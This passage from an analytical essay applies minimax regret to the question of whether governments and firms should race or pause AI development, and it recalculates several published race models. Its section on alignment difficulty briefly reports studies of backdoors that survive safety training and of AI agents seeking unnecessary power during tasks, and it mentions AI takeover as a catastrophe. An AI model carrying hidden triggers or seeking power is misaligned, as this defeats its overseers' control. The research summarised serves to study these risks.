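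Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, work through a simple case. Surveillance is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if she is ill. Aggressive treatment neutralises the disease but has side effects, so it is worth *u* either way, where *u* lies between 0 and 1. If the chance of illness is *p*, surveillance is worth 1 − *p* on average, and it is the better choice when *p* is below 1 − *u*. The doctor knows only that *p* lies between a lowest value *p*₁ and a highest value *p*₂, with 1 − *u* somewhere in between. The largest regrets are then

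surveillance: *p*₂ − (1 − *u*)

aggressive treatment: (1 − *u*) − *p*₁

and minimax regret favours aggressive treatment when (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 > 1 − *u*. In other words, the doctor acts as if the chance of illness were at the midpoint of its range.

In the AI example, racing corresponds to surveillance and pausing to aggressive treatment. With *u* at 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. If the chance of catastrophe lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the midpoint is 0.3, so racing has the smaller maximum regret. Listing the outcomes as states has the same effect as letting the chance take any value from 0 to 1, because certain safety and certain catastrophe are the ends of that range. The midpoint is then 0.5, so pausing has the smaller maximum regret. Dominitz and Manski note that medical statisticians usually allow the full range when they calculate confidence intervals for a chance of illness. They cannot readily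 explain the practice, since the clinicians they have observed rarely think every value equally possible.

The medical case is a strong argument for using chances as the states. If the outcomes were the states, a woman with a one-in-a-thousand risk of cancer would have preventive surgery whenever life after it was worth more than 0.5. No amount of data on women like her could change the decision unless it ruled cancer out. Wald also averaged over chance within each state, and Dominitz and Manski explain that he judged a decision procedure by its average performance across the samples the state might produce. The test of Savage's ladder relied on the same averaging.

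But a woman's chance of illness is a frequency among similar patients, and nobody has a record of similar civilisations that built advanced AI. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a 15 per cent chance of doom differs in kind from the chance that a bridge will collapse. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Irving adds that the number isn't meant to be precise and reflects unresolved basic disputes. If there is already a fact about whether current methods can achieve alignment, the 50 per cent describes Irving's uncertainty, and Savage's full description of the world would include that fact.

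The same model can sometimes fit both readings. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms racing to develop a dangerous technology, where each advance has a known chance of causing a disaster that ends all profits. They note that this is equivalent to a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses some unknown threshold. The distinction makes no difference to their firms, which maximise expected profit, but it would matter a great deal under minimax regret. Suppose racing means ten more steps, each with a 3 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through all ten is about 74 per cent, so racing is worth 74 and pausing 60, and racing has no regret. If the analyst instead lists "the threshold lies within the next ten steps" and "it lies further on" as states, the maximum regret is again 60 for racing and 40 for pausing, so pausing wins.

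### RAND's model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) averaged over the risk of catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

In the model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the baseline country develops it with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war.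 Here are one country's expected payoffs.

| | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating. If the rival chooses baseline, the country gains the same amount by accelerating but loses *c*. So when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When *c* is greater, each country does better by matching the other, and mutual restraint can last if both expect it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, also finds that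 adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Let *x* be 0.25, *A* − *B* be 100 and *c* be 8. These numbers are invented, because the model is purely algebraic. Payoffs are in points above *B*. If its rival chooses baseline, the country gets 67 from accelerating and 50 from baseline. If its rival accelerates, the country gets 42 from accelerating and 17 from baseline. Accelerating dominates and has no regret, while baseline's largest regret is 25.

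In the model, a cost *c* of 8 could be a certain loss of 8 or a 10 per cent chance of losing 80. Abraham and colleagues don't use minimax regret or the splits that follow, which are added to their model here. The 10 per cent chance can be represented by two states, one in which accelerated development would cause the loss of 80 and one in which it would not.

| State | Baseline | Accelerated | Accelerated minus baseline |
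|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chooses baseline, no hazard | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Rival chooses baseline, hazard | 50 | −5 | −55 |
| Rival accelerates, no hazard | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Rival accelerates, hazard | −55 | −30 | 25 |

Accelerating now has a largest regret of 55 and baseline has 25, so minimax regret favours baseline. The calculation no longer uses the 10 per cent.

The payoffs still average over who gets to AGI first. To make that part of the state, the analyst needs to know who would be first if the country kept to baseline and who would be first if it accelerated. The model gives the probability of each outcome but not their joint probability. Suppose accelerating never makes the country lose first place. The country would then be first either way, second either way, or first only by accelerating. If it would be first only by accelerating and there is no hazard, baseline has a regret of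 100, the whole difference between first and second place. If its position would be the same either way, the rival chooses baseline and the hazard is real, accelerating has a regret of 80. These are the largest regrets for each option, so minimax regret again favors accelerating.

The point at which each verdict changes can be worked out for any values. Let *L* be the loss if the hazard is real.

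- **Only the rival's choice is a state.** Baseline's largest regret is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and accelerating's is *c* minus that amount, or zero if this is negative. Accelerating wins when *c* < (1 − 2*x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 50 here.
- **The hazard is also a state.** The same calculation applies with *L* in place of *c*, so accelerating wins only when *L* is below 50.
- **Who would be first is a state too.** Accelerating's largest regret is *L* and baseline's is *A* − *B*, so accelerating wins when *L* is below 100.

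Making the hazard a state therefore replaces the expected loss with the full loss, as if the hazard were certain. Splitting the states by who would be first likewise makes the country count the whole prize instead of a 25-point increase in its chance of winning it. The value of *x* no longer matters, so a country that could raise its chance by only one percentage point would get the same verdict. The second split reverses the verdict of the first because a loss of 80 lies between the two thresholds.

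The result depends heavily on the assumption that accelerating never loses the country first place. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this could fail if fast development causes minor accidents, which lead to a public backlash and stall progress. If the country would be first only by keeping to baseline, and the hazard is real, accelerating loses both the 100 and the 80. Its largest regret becomes 180, compared with 100 for baseline, so minimax regret selects baseline however small *L* is.

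The verdict also depends on the kind of catastrophe. The model subtracts the same amount for a catastrophe whether a country comes first or second, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the catastrophe is human extinction and reduces both countries' payoffs to zero, accelerating has a largest regret of *A*, which occurs when the country would have come first without accelerating. Baseline's largest regret is still *A* − *B*. Since the model assumes that *B*, the payoff for coming second, is positive, baseline's largest regret is smaller by *B*.

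Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might put *B* close to zero. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that, if so, a race would be self-defeating, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. In terms of the RAND model, *L* would grow along with *A* − *B*. The thresholds depend only on the ratio of *L* to *A* − *B*, so doubling both would not change any of the verdicts.

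The model also averages over when AGI arrives. In a version with many rounds, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the countries earn smaller returns while they wait. Suppose *p* is one half and baseline earns 2 points more per round than accelerating, whatever the rival does. The average wait is one round, so accelerating loses 2 points on average and still dominates. But if each possible length of wait is a state, accelerating's regret grows by 2 with every extra round and has no upper limit. With *c* averaged at 8 as before, accelerating's regret passes baseline's 25 after 22 rounds. The chance of a wait that long is about one in four million, but including it as a state would reverse the verdict.

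In these calculations, baseline means ordinary development with more attention to risk, and AGI arrives whichever strategy the countries choose, so none of them evaluates a pause. The model also includes no catastrophic loss from baseline development itself.

### An argument that nobody can pause

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, the LessWrong essay that applies minimax regret directly, argues that a real pause would need four conditions and denies that any of them holds. The contest would have to continue indefinitely, so that the value of future cooperation could outweigh the gain from cheating. Each side would have to be able to verify the others' compliance. Pausing would have to be rational, and uncertainty would have to favour caution.

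The writer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Owning a bomb doesn't end the contest, and everyone would notice its use within minutes. With AI, a country could secretly cross a capability threshold after which its lead sustains itself and its rivals have to give in. The writer also argues that inspectors could not tell a covert programme from ordinary AI work until it had crossed that threshold.

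The essay presents its minimax regret argument as holding even if both earlier points are wrong. The argument uses five quantities: the probability that a rival secretly defects, the probability that defection succeeds, the value of being the only holder of superintelligence, the penalty for getting caught, and the value of the status quo. The essay gives ranges for the probabilities instead of single figures, as Manski does for the chance of illness. It treats the value of winning as astronomically large but finite, to avoid arguments in which a tiny chance of an infinite prize outweighs everything else. It assumes only that nobody can rule out secret defection or its success, and that winning is worth more than the status quo and the risk of getting caught.

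The writer treats sanctions or a military strike as a limited penalty compared with permanent subordination, and concludes that pausing is "robustly dominated". That claim is too strong if "dominated" has its usual meaning, because a defector who gets caught would have done better by pausing. The essay's argument is about the size of the two regrets. The writer also concedes in a footnote that one could dispute whether the penalty is small if it could mean nuclear war.

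The commenter's objection that AI systems might be the winners adds a state to this argument. The values below are invented to show its effect. Sole control of superintelligence is worth 100, safe development after a joint pause 90, being caught defecting 70, subordination to a rival 20, and catastrophe 0.

| State | Defect | Pause | Defect minus pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival secretly builds, and whoever is first controls the AI | 100 | 20 | 80 |
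| Rival keeps the pause and catches any defector | 70 | 90 | −20 |
| Rival keeps the pause, and nobody could control AI built now | 0 | 90 | −90 |

With only the top two states, defecting has a largest regret of 20 and pausing has 80, so defecting wins easily. The state in which nobody could control the AI raises defecting's largest regret to 90, and pausing wins. The limited penalty no longer matters. The verdict now depends on two very large losses: the fall from sole control to subordination, and the fall from safe development to catastrophe. Defecting wins if

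(sole control − safe development after a pause) > (subordination − catastrophe).

With these values, sole control is only 10 points better than safe development after a pause, while subordination is 20 points better than catastrophe. Someone who thought life under a rival's AI was nearly as bad as extinction, and valued subordination at 5, would defect.

The writer conceded that winning might be a lottery, but argued that adding alignment risk does not make verification easier, because an observer cannot tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or for defection. The commenter's proposed restrictions on chip factories and data centres would be easier to check than software. But the threshold depends on capability, and a breakthrough might reach it with less computing power than expected. The writer also feared that a pause would favour the most reckless defectors, and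 that people would keep disagreeing about whether it was making AI safer.

Most of this reply cannot affect a minimax regret verdict. Harder verification makes it more likely that a rival is building in secret, but the table already includes that possibility, and minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. The point about reckless defectors can affect the verdict because it suggests another state. Suppose the rival is building in secret and its AI would escape control, but a more careful country could build AI first and keep control of it. In that state, defecting is worth 100 and pausing 0. Pausing's largest regret rises to 100, compared with 90 for defecting, so minimax regret again favors defecting.

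This state exists only if alignment is moderately difficult, so that careful developers succeed where careless ones fail. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that if alignment is hard, everyone dies even if a safety-conscious developer wins. The case for defecting therefore holds only if alignment is too hard for the rival but easy enough for the defector, and the case for pausing holds only if it is too hard now but manageable later. It is unclear whether either possibility can be ruled out.

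### How hard alignment is

Researchers still disagree widely about how hard alignment is. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that we should expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less pessimistic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. The post uses a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to solving P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science, and argues that little evidence so far rules out the Apollo level. A reader replied that today's models have turned out human-like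 instead of ruthlessly single-minded, which counts against the older and more pessimistic predictions.

According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Hubinger said in September 2026 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was more than 10 per cent. A few weeks later, Irving put it at about 50 per cent. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 in the example at the start of this section therefore roughly spans the estimates of two people who have worked on AI safety inside leading organisations. It is a range of opinion, and the true chance, if there is one, may lie outside it.

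Measurements also have not settled whether alignment gets harder as models grow. Canale (2026) reviewed earlier studies in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* and found that the answer depends on the problem. Larger models were more inclined to flatter users and more vulnerable to poisoned training data, but they were better at judging how confident to be, and some kinds of safety training worked better on them.

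Canale then measured the effort needed to bring a fault below a fixed level in models of different sizes. If effort grows as *N*^α, where *N* is the model's size, an exponent α below 1 means that effort grows more slowly than the model. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for a tendency to state risky dispositions. A model ten times larger would need slightly less effort to correct false answers and about three times as much to correct risky dispositions. For flattery, the exponent was about 0.89, too uncertain to classify. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden fault set off by a trigger. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes when the trigger was unknown.

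These results are encouraging for some faults, but they don't extend easily to the systems people worry about. The exponents rose towards 1 in the largest models. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of several such power laws, measurements on small models will underestimate the exponent for large ones. The paper makes no claim about the most advanced models. The paper also suggests that "alignment hard" is a merged state, since a developer might find flattery easy to correct and hidden faults very hard.

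Results from tests of how models behave are similarly mixed. *SysAdmin* (2026) measured how often AI models tried to gain unnecessary power while carrying out computer tasks. They did so in 1.0 per cent of runs that took five turns or fewer and in 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20. If longer tasks bring more misbehaviour, more capable systems could be more dangerous, because people will give them longer tasks. But the overall correlation between run length and power-seeking was weak. It was significant within Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 and absent in four other models, and Gemini's correlation may be due to its inventing more facts on longer tasks.

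AI can also do some alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten known faults, with a baseline of 28 human participants who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. All ten faults can be measured with public benchmarks or automated audits, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers such research and argues that developers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot, and that the methods may fail on stronger models.

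For an analyst who uses chances as states, this evidence could change the verdict. If further work narrowed the range in the opening example from 0.1–0.5 to 0.4–0.5, the midpoint would pass 0.4 and the analyst would switch from racing to pausing. If the states are outcomes, the same evidence would have no effect, because it would not rule any of them out. Irving expects the main disputes to remain open until it is too late to change course. If that is right, an analyst who uses outcomes will have the same list of states for as long as a decision is possible.

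### Whether a pause lowers the risk or delays it

In the opening example, pausing was worth 60 however hard alignment was. In practice, its value depends on what happens when the pause ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop for good, which removes all future risk while they continue to profit from the technology they have. Developers who only paused would later return to the same unknown threshold. The pause would lower the risk only if they learned during it where the threshold was or how to cross it safely.

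*AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether researchers would learn much during a pause. It argues that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study and made little progress with theory and toy experiments. It calls this period the last "pause" and considers alignment work almost inseparable from capabilities work. The comparison is weaker now, because researchers who paused today would still have very capable models to study. The work on automated researchers shows that some faults can be reduced in existing models. However, if the most serious faults appear only in systems beyond human ability, a concern raised in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a pause at the present level would not let anyone test remedies for them directly.

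Other researchers think effort makes a large difference. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He believes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent. *AI pause the case for ASAP* gives a different reason to expect lasting benefits. It argues that stopping takes time, so a government that waits for clear danger may be too late, and that building the machinery for one pause makes a later one easier. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This result shows how widespread the concern is, but not how much a pause would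 reduce the danger.

Whether a pause lowers the risk or only delays it can decide the verdict under both readings of the states. In a case without rivals where a pause reduces the value of success by a tenth, safe AI is worth 90 after a pause and 100 without one. If the pause leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged at *p*, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) and pausing 90(1 − *p*), so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. If the pause lowers the chance to Greenblatt's 7 per cent, pausing is worth 83.7. With the chance from racing still between 0.1 and 0.5, racing's largest regret is 33.7 and pausing's is 6.3, so minimax regret favours pausing.

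An analyst who lists outcomes gets the same two verdicts. Suppose racing is worth 100 and pausing 90 if alignment is easy, and both are worth 0 if it is hard and will stay hard. Racing dominates in a table with only those two states. Now add a state in which alignment is too hard now but solvable with more time, where racing is worth 0 and pausing 90. Racing's largest regret is then 90 and pausing's is 10, so minimax regret favours pausing. Here, whether more time would help matters more than how hard alignment is, but far fewer studies have tried to measure how much time would help. Greenblatt's 7 per cent also assumes that countries cooperate, so a government cannot count on it without knowing how its rivals would respond to a pause.

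## Race models recalculated with rivals that react

In the tables so far, a rival does the same thing whether the government races or pauses. The RAND model guarantees this by having both countries choose at the same time. In practice, governments and companies watch each other, and much of the argument over pausing is about how a rival would respond.

### Why regret needs act-independent states

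Regret compares an act with the best alternative in the same column, so the calculation works only if that column would still have described the world after a different choice. In the earlier example, the government gets 50 from racing, 10 from pausing while its rivals build, and 100 from pausing while they abstain. If the rivals build, the calculation gives racing no regret, because 50 is more than 10. But if they are building only because the government is racing, they would have abstained had it paused, and it would have received 100. The calculation leaves out this loss of 50 because the 100 is in the other column.

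Which state obtains therefore must not depend on the act chosen. Titelbaum notes in *Decision Theory* that Savage saw the problem and required this independence. A rival's decision often fails the requirement, as does a warning shot that comes only if somebody is building AI.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey illustrated the error with nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*. Titelbaum assigns these values to the example, assuming that the rival country arms or disarms along with us.

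| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

War is worse when both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them because of the risk of accidents. Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace, so it dominates arming. Its maximum regret is 0, while arming's is 50, so minimax regret also favours disarming. But believers in deterrence think arming makes war less likely. If the chance of war is 10 per cent with weapons and 80 per cent without, arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30.

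The dominance argument needs the extra premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same ..." (quoted in *Commonplaces and Comments 5*, a 2011 blog post on Jeffrey's book). A supporter of disarmament could still defend that premise by conceding that weapons deter attack but arguing that they raise the risk of accidental war by the same amount.

Jeffrey's remedy was to let the probabilities of the states depend on the act, as in the deterrence calculation. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so the analyst has to change the states instead.

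### States that say what a rival would do

The philosopher David Lewis described suitable states in 1981 and called them dependency hypotheses. In the definition that *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes, each is "a maximally specific proposition" about how the things a person cares about depend causally on what that person does now. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that, in simple cases, a dependency hypothesis lists the outcome each act would bring. Choosing an act brings about one of the listed outcomes but does not change which list is true.

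If each side can only race or pause, a response state specifies what the rival would do if we raced and what it would do if we paused. Each of these can be either race or pause, so there are four response states.

| Response state | If we race | If we pause |
|---|---|---|
| Always builds | Both race | We abstain alone |
| Always abstains | We race alone | Both abstain |
| Copies us | Both race | Both abstain |
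| Does the opposite | We race alone | We abstain alone |

"Copies us" means that our choice affects the rival's, not just that the two are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two isolated players who think so alike that if one cooperates, the other probably will too, though neither can influence the other. Two governments with similar advisers might be in that position. A pause by one would be evidence that the other will pause, but the true state would still be "always builds" or "always abstains". Some philosophers think such evidence is a reason to pause, but an analyst who uses Lewis's states has to disregard it.

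Jeffrey's example also has four such states. In the original two, the country gets either war or peace whatever it does. In the deterrence state, war comes only if the country disarms. In the provocation state, war comes only if it arms, because weapons provoke an attack. If the analyst adds the deterrence state to the original two, disarming has a regret of 50 there and ties with arming. If the analyst then adds the provocation state, arming has a regret of 150 and disarming wins again.

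### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrices

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They summarise the stages of their argument in four payoff matrices, which are the same for both sides.

| Matrix | Both abstain | Race alone | Both race | Abstain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
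| Higher risk | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Better cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Supporters of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI takeover and preventive war, and aligning the AI would remove only some of them. They also lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A rival close behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. They raise the value of mutual restraint because working together has benefits.

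The cautious option in the race models is not racing, which is weaker than a halt, so "pause" in the next two tables covers any such restraint. These are the regrets in every response state.

| Response state | Supporters' view | Higher risk | Smaller prize | Better cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always builds | Race 0, pause 2 | Race 0, pause 1 | Race 0, pause 1 | Race 0, pause 1 |
| Always abstains | Race 0, pause 1 | Race 0, pause 1 | Race 0, pause 0 | Race 2, pause 0 |
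| Copies us | Race 1, pause 0 | Race 2, pause 0 | Race 2, pause 0 | Race 4, pause 0 |
| Does the opposite | Race 0, pause 4 | Race 0, pause 4 | Race 0, pause 3 | Race 0, pause 3 |

The verdict depends on which states the analyst lists. The numbers in brackets are the largest regrets of racing and pausing, in that order.

| States listed | Supporters' view | Higher risk | Smaller prize | Better cooperation |
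|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always builds, always abstains | Race (0, 2) | Race (0, 1) | Race (0, 1) | Pause (2, 1) |
| The same, and copies us | Race (1, 2) | Pause (2, 1) | Pause (2, 1) | Pause (4, 1) |
| All four | Race (1, 4) | Race (2, 4) | Race (2, 3) | Pause (4, 3) |

When the only states are the rival's choices, racing has no regret in the first three matrices, even though two of them are meant to illustrate a case against racing. Adding a state in which the rival copies us shifts the verdict in those two towards pausing, and adding one in which the rival does the opposite shifts it back towards racing.

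The top and bottom rows of verdicts agree, and they would agree whatever the payoffs. With all four response states, every outcome of racing appears alongside every outcome of pausing, so the rule compares midpoints. Racing wins if

race alone + both race > both abstain + abstain alone.

If the only states are "always builds" and "always abstains", racing's leads in the two states add up to the difference between the same two sums, so the test is identical. Adding both response states therefore gives the same verdict as the table that ignored responses, and the verdict can differ only if the analyst leaves a state out.

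Leaving a state out is often sensible. In Titelbaum's example, a student values passing an exam at 18 after studying and 20 without studying, and failing at −5 after studying and −3 without. If the only states are "pass" and "fail", not studying has no regret. If the student adds the state "passes only by studying", not studying has a maximum regret of 21 and studying only 2, so minimax regret favours studying. But if the student also adds "passes only by not studying", studying has a maximum regret of 25, and the rule foolishly favours not studying again. Anyone would leave out that last state because of what they know about exams.

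Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order, but the order alone does not always settle a minimax regret verdict. The supporters' view and the higher-risk matrix rank the four outcomes identically, yet "copies us" reverses the verdict in one and not in the other. The pausing verdicts for better cooperation also depend on more than the order. If the numbers were 5, 4, 3 and 0, which keep the same order, racing would win in all three rows. Only the racing verdicts in the top and bottom rows follow from the order alone, because racing is at least as good as pausing whichever the rival chooses.

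The value of abstaining alone in the smaller-prize matrix is also questionable. It stays at 0, but losing the race should be less of a disaster if winning it gives less power over others. If the value were raised to 1, minimax regret would produce a tie with two states, favor a pause once "copies us" is added, and produce another tie with all four.

### How much less likely a rival would have to be

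Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that opponents are "substantially less likely" to race if a country holds back. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. Their case therefore rests on influencing the rival, which the two-state table excludes. It is also a claim about likelihood, and minimax regret ignores how likely the "copies us" state is once it is in the table.

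Lewis's states can include such claims if they specify chances. He doubted that there is always a fact about what would happen, such as how an untossed coin would land, and allowed hypotheses that specify the chances instead. Suppose the rival will certainly race if we race, and will race with chance *q* if we pause. In the higher-risk matrix, racing is then worth 1 and pausing is worth 3(1 − *q*), so pausing is better if *q* is below two thirds. The threshold is one third under the supporters' view, two thirds for the smaller prize and four fifths with better cooperation.

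If the analyst knows only a range for *q*, applying minimax regret means comparing the midpoint of that range with these thresholds, as in the doctor's choice of treatment. For a range from 0 to 1, the verdict is to race in the matrix for the supporters' view and to pause in the other three. For a range from 0.6 to 0.9, it is to race in all but the cooperation matrix. Evidence about *q* can therefore strengthen or weaken the argument that restraint spreads, although nobody has yet estimated *q*.

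### Evidence on whether restraint would spread

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why a rival would be less likely to race if a country holds back. A country that races convinces its opponents that they must race too, so the belief in a race can become self-fulfilling. A country that holds back can also discourage a racing opponent by other means, such as agreements, sanctions and threats of sabotage. They are unsure about the threats, because mutual sabotage could escalate to missile strikes on data centres, and they have few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement.

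In mid-2025, they also argued that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and developers released many leading models openly. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or known investment that it was pursuing such a race.

China's restraint in 2025 can be read in two ways, depending on whether the United States was racing at the time. If neither country was racing, the restraint fits "always abstains" and "copies us", and it counts against the two states in which the rival builds after we hold back. But the American government had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. If the United States was already racing, the restraint fits "always abstains" and "does the opposite", and a rival that does the opposite would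 build if we paused. Either way, the evidence is from 2025 and may not hold now.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute cited a roadmap to superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not what the Chinese government would allow if the United States stopped.

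The LessWrong essay against pausing centers on the fear of secret defection, which covers two different states. A rival that would build openly if we raced and secretly if we paused "always builds". A rival that would build only because our pause gave it an opening "does the opposite". In the higher-risk matrix, pausing has a regret of 1 against the first kind of rival and 4 against the second. The two differ in whether the rival would build if we raced, but people who warn that a rival would exploit a pause usually describe only what it would do after we paused.

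Root also lets the rival choose sabotage. In the simplest version of his game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If a rival can race, abstain or sabotage, there are nine response states instead of four, so an analyst has more to justify or exclude.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues model two countries, one of which may be ahead. The first to reach superintelligence gets a payoff of 1 if it is safe, and the other gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and both countries lose an amount *C* if that happens. Pausing means developing more slowly without this risk, so one country still wins if both pause. The countries choose at the same time, and Roussel and colleagues work out each one's best reply to the other's choice.

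When the rivals are equally capable and the winner takes everything, their formulas give these best replies. The uncertainty parameter is meant to represent doubt about whether superintelligence can be built.

| Best reply | *C* if uncertainty is 0.1 | *C* if uncertainty is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race whatever the other does | Below 1.59 | Below 0.76 |
| Copy the other | 1.59 to 8.86 | 0.76 to 2.16 |
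| Pause whatever the other does | Above 8.86 | Above 2.16 |

More uncertainty lowers both thresholds, so a smaller feared loss is enough to make a mutual pause stable. It can also change a laggard's response. Suppose one country leads by 0.2 on the model's capability scale and *C* is 2. With uncertainty at 0.1, the leader would pause whatever happened and the laggard would race whatever happened. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. With uncertainty at 0.2, the laggard would copy the leader, and both would pause.

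Despite the parameter's name, the formulas contain no outcome in which superintelligence proves impossible, since one country always wins. A higher value makes the winner depend less on capability and speed, so countries gain less by racing. Real doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible might also reduce the gain from racing, but it might make a pause seem pointless too.

The three tables used for the matrices can also be calculated for the model. With equal capability, uncertainty at 0.1 and *C* at 2, the payoffs in hundredths are 50 if both pause, 45 for racing alone, 12.5 if both race and −6.3 for pausing alone. With two states, the largest regrets are 5 for racing and 19 for pausing, so racing wins. Adding the "copies us" state raises the largest regret for racing to 37.5, so pausing wins. Then adding the "does the opposite" state raises the largest regret for pausing to 51,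 so racing wins again.

But the model also implies a best reply for the rival, and it is never "does the opposite". Roussel and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formulas. Let *x* be the cost at which a country stops racing against a pausing rival, and *y* the cost at which it stops racing against a racing rival. Then *y* + 1 = *k*(*x* + 1), where *k* depends on speed and uncertainty and is greater than 1 whenever *x* is above zero. A country would do the opposite only if its cost were at least *y* but below *x*, and no such cost exists. If the rival's cost is also 2, its best reply is to copy us. With "copies us" as the only state left, racing has a regret of 37.5 and pausing has none.

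That conclusion assumes the rival's view of the danger is known. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, so it is of little use for estimating China's threshold. The paper also shares a co-author, Dung, with the earlier one, so the two are not independent. Two other co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

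### Rivals that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time instead of choosing once. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what is safe, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the firms can advance at the pace of safety research, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

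In the middle case, knowing a rival's interests would not tell a government whether the rival "always builds" or "copies us". One rival could race for ever, while another with identical profits and fears could slow down once its competitor does.

In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower keeps racing, and once they are level, both continue at the same speed. An observer who saw only the first stage could mistakenly conclude that the follower was ignoring the leader's restraint.

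One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples allows a regret calculation. The leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the limit of safety. It can race, or slow down until the follower catches up and then copy the follower. The figures are the leader's discounted profits, as multiples of its current rate of profit.

| | Follower slows once level | Follower never slows |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
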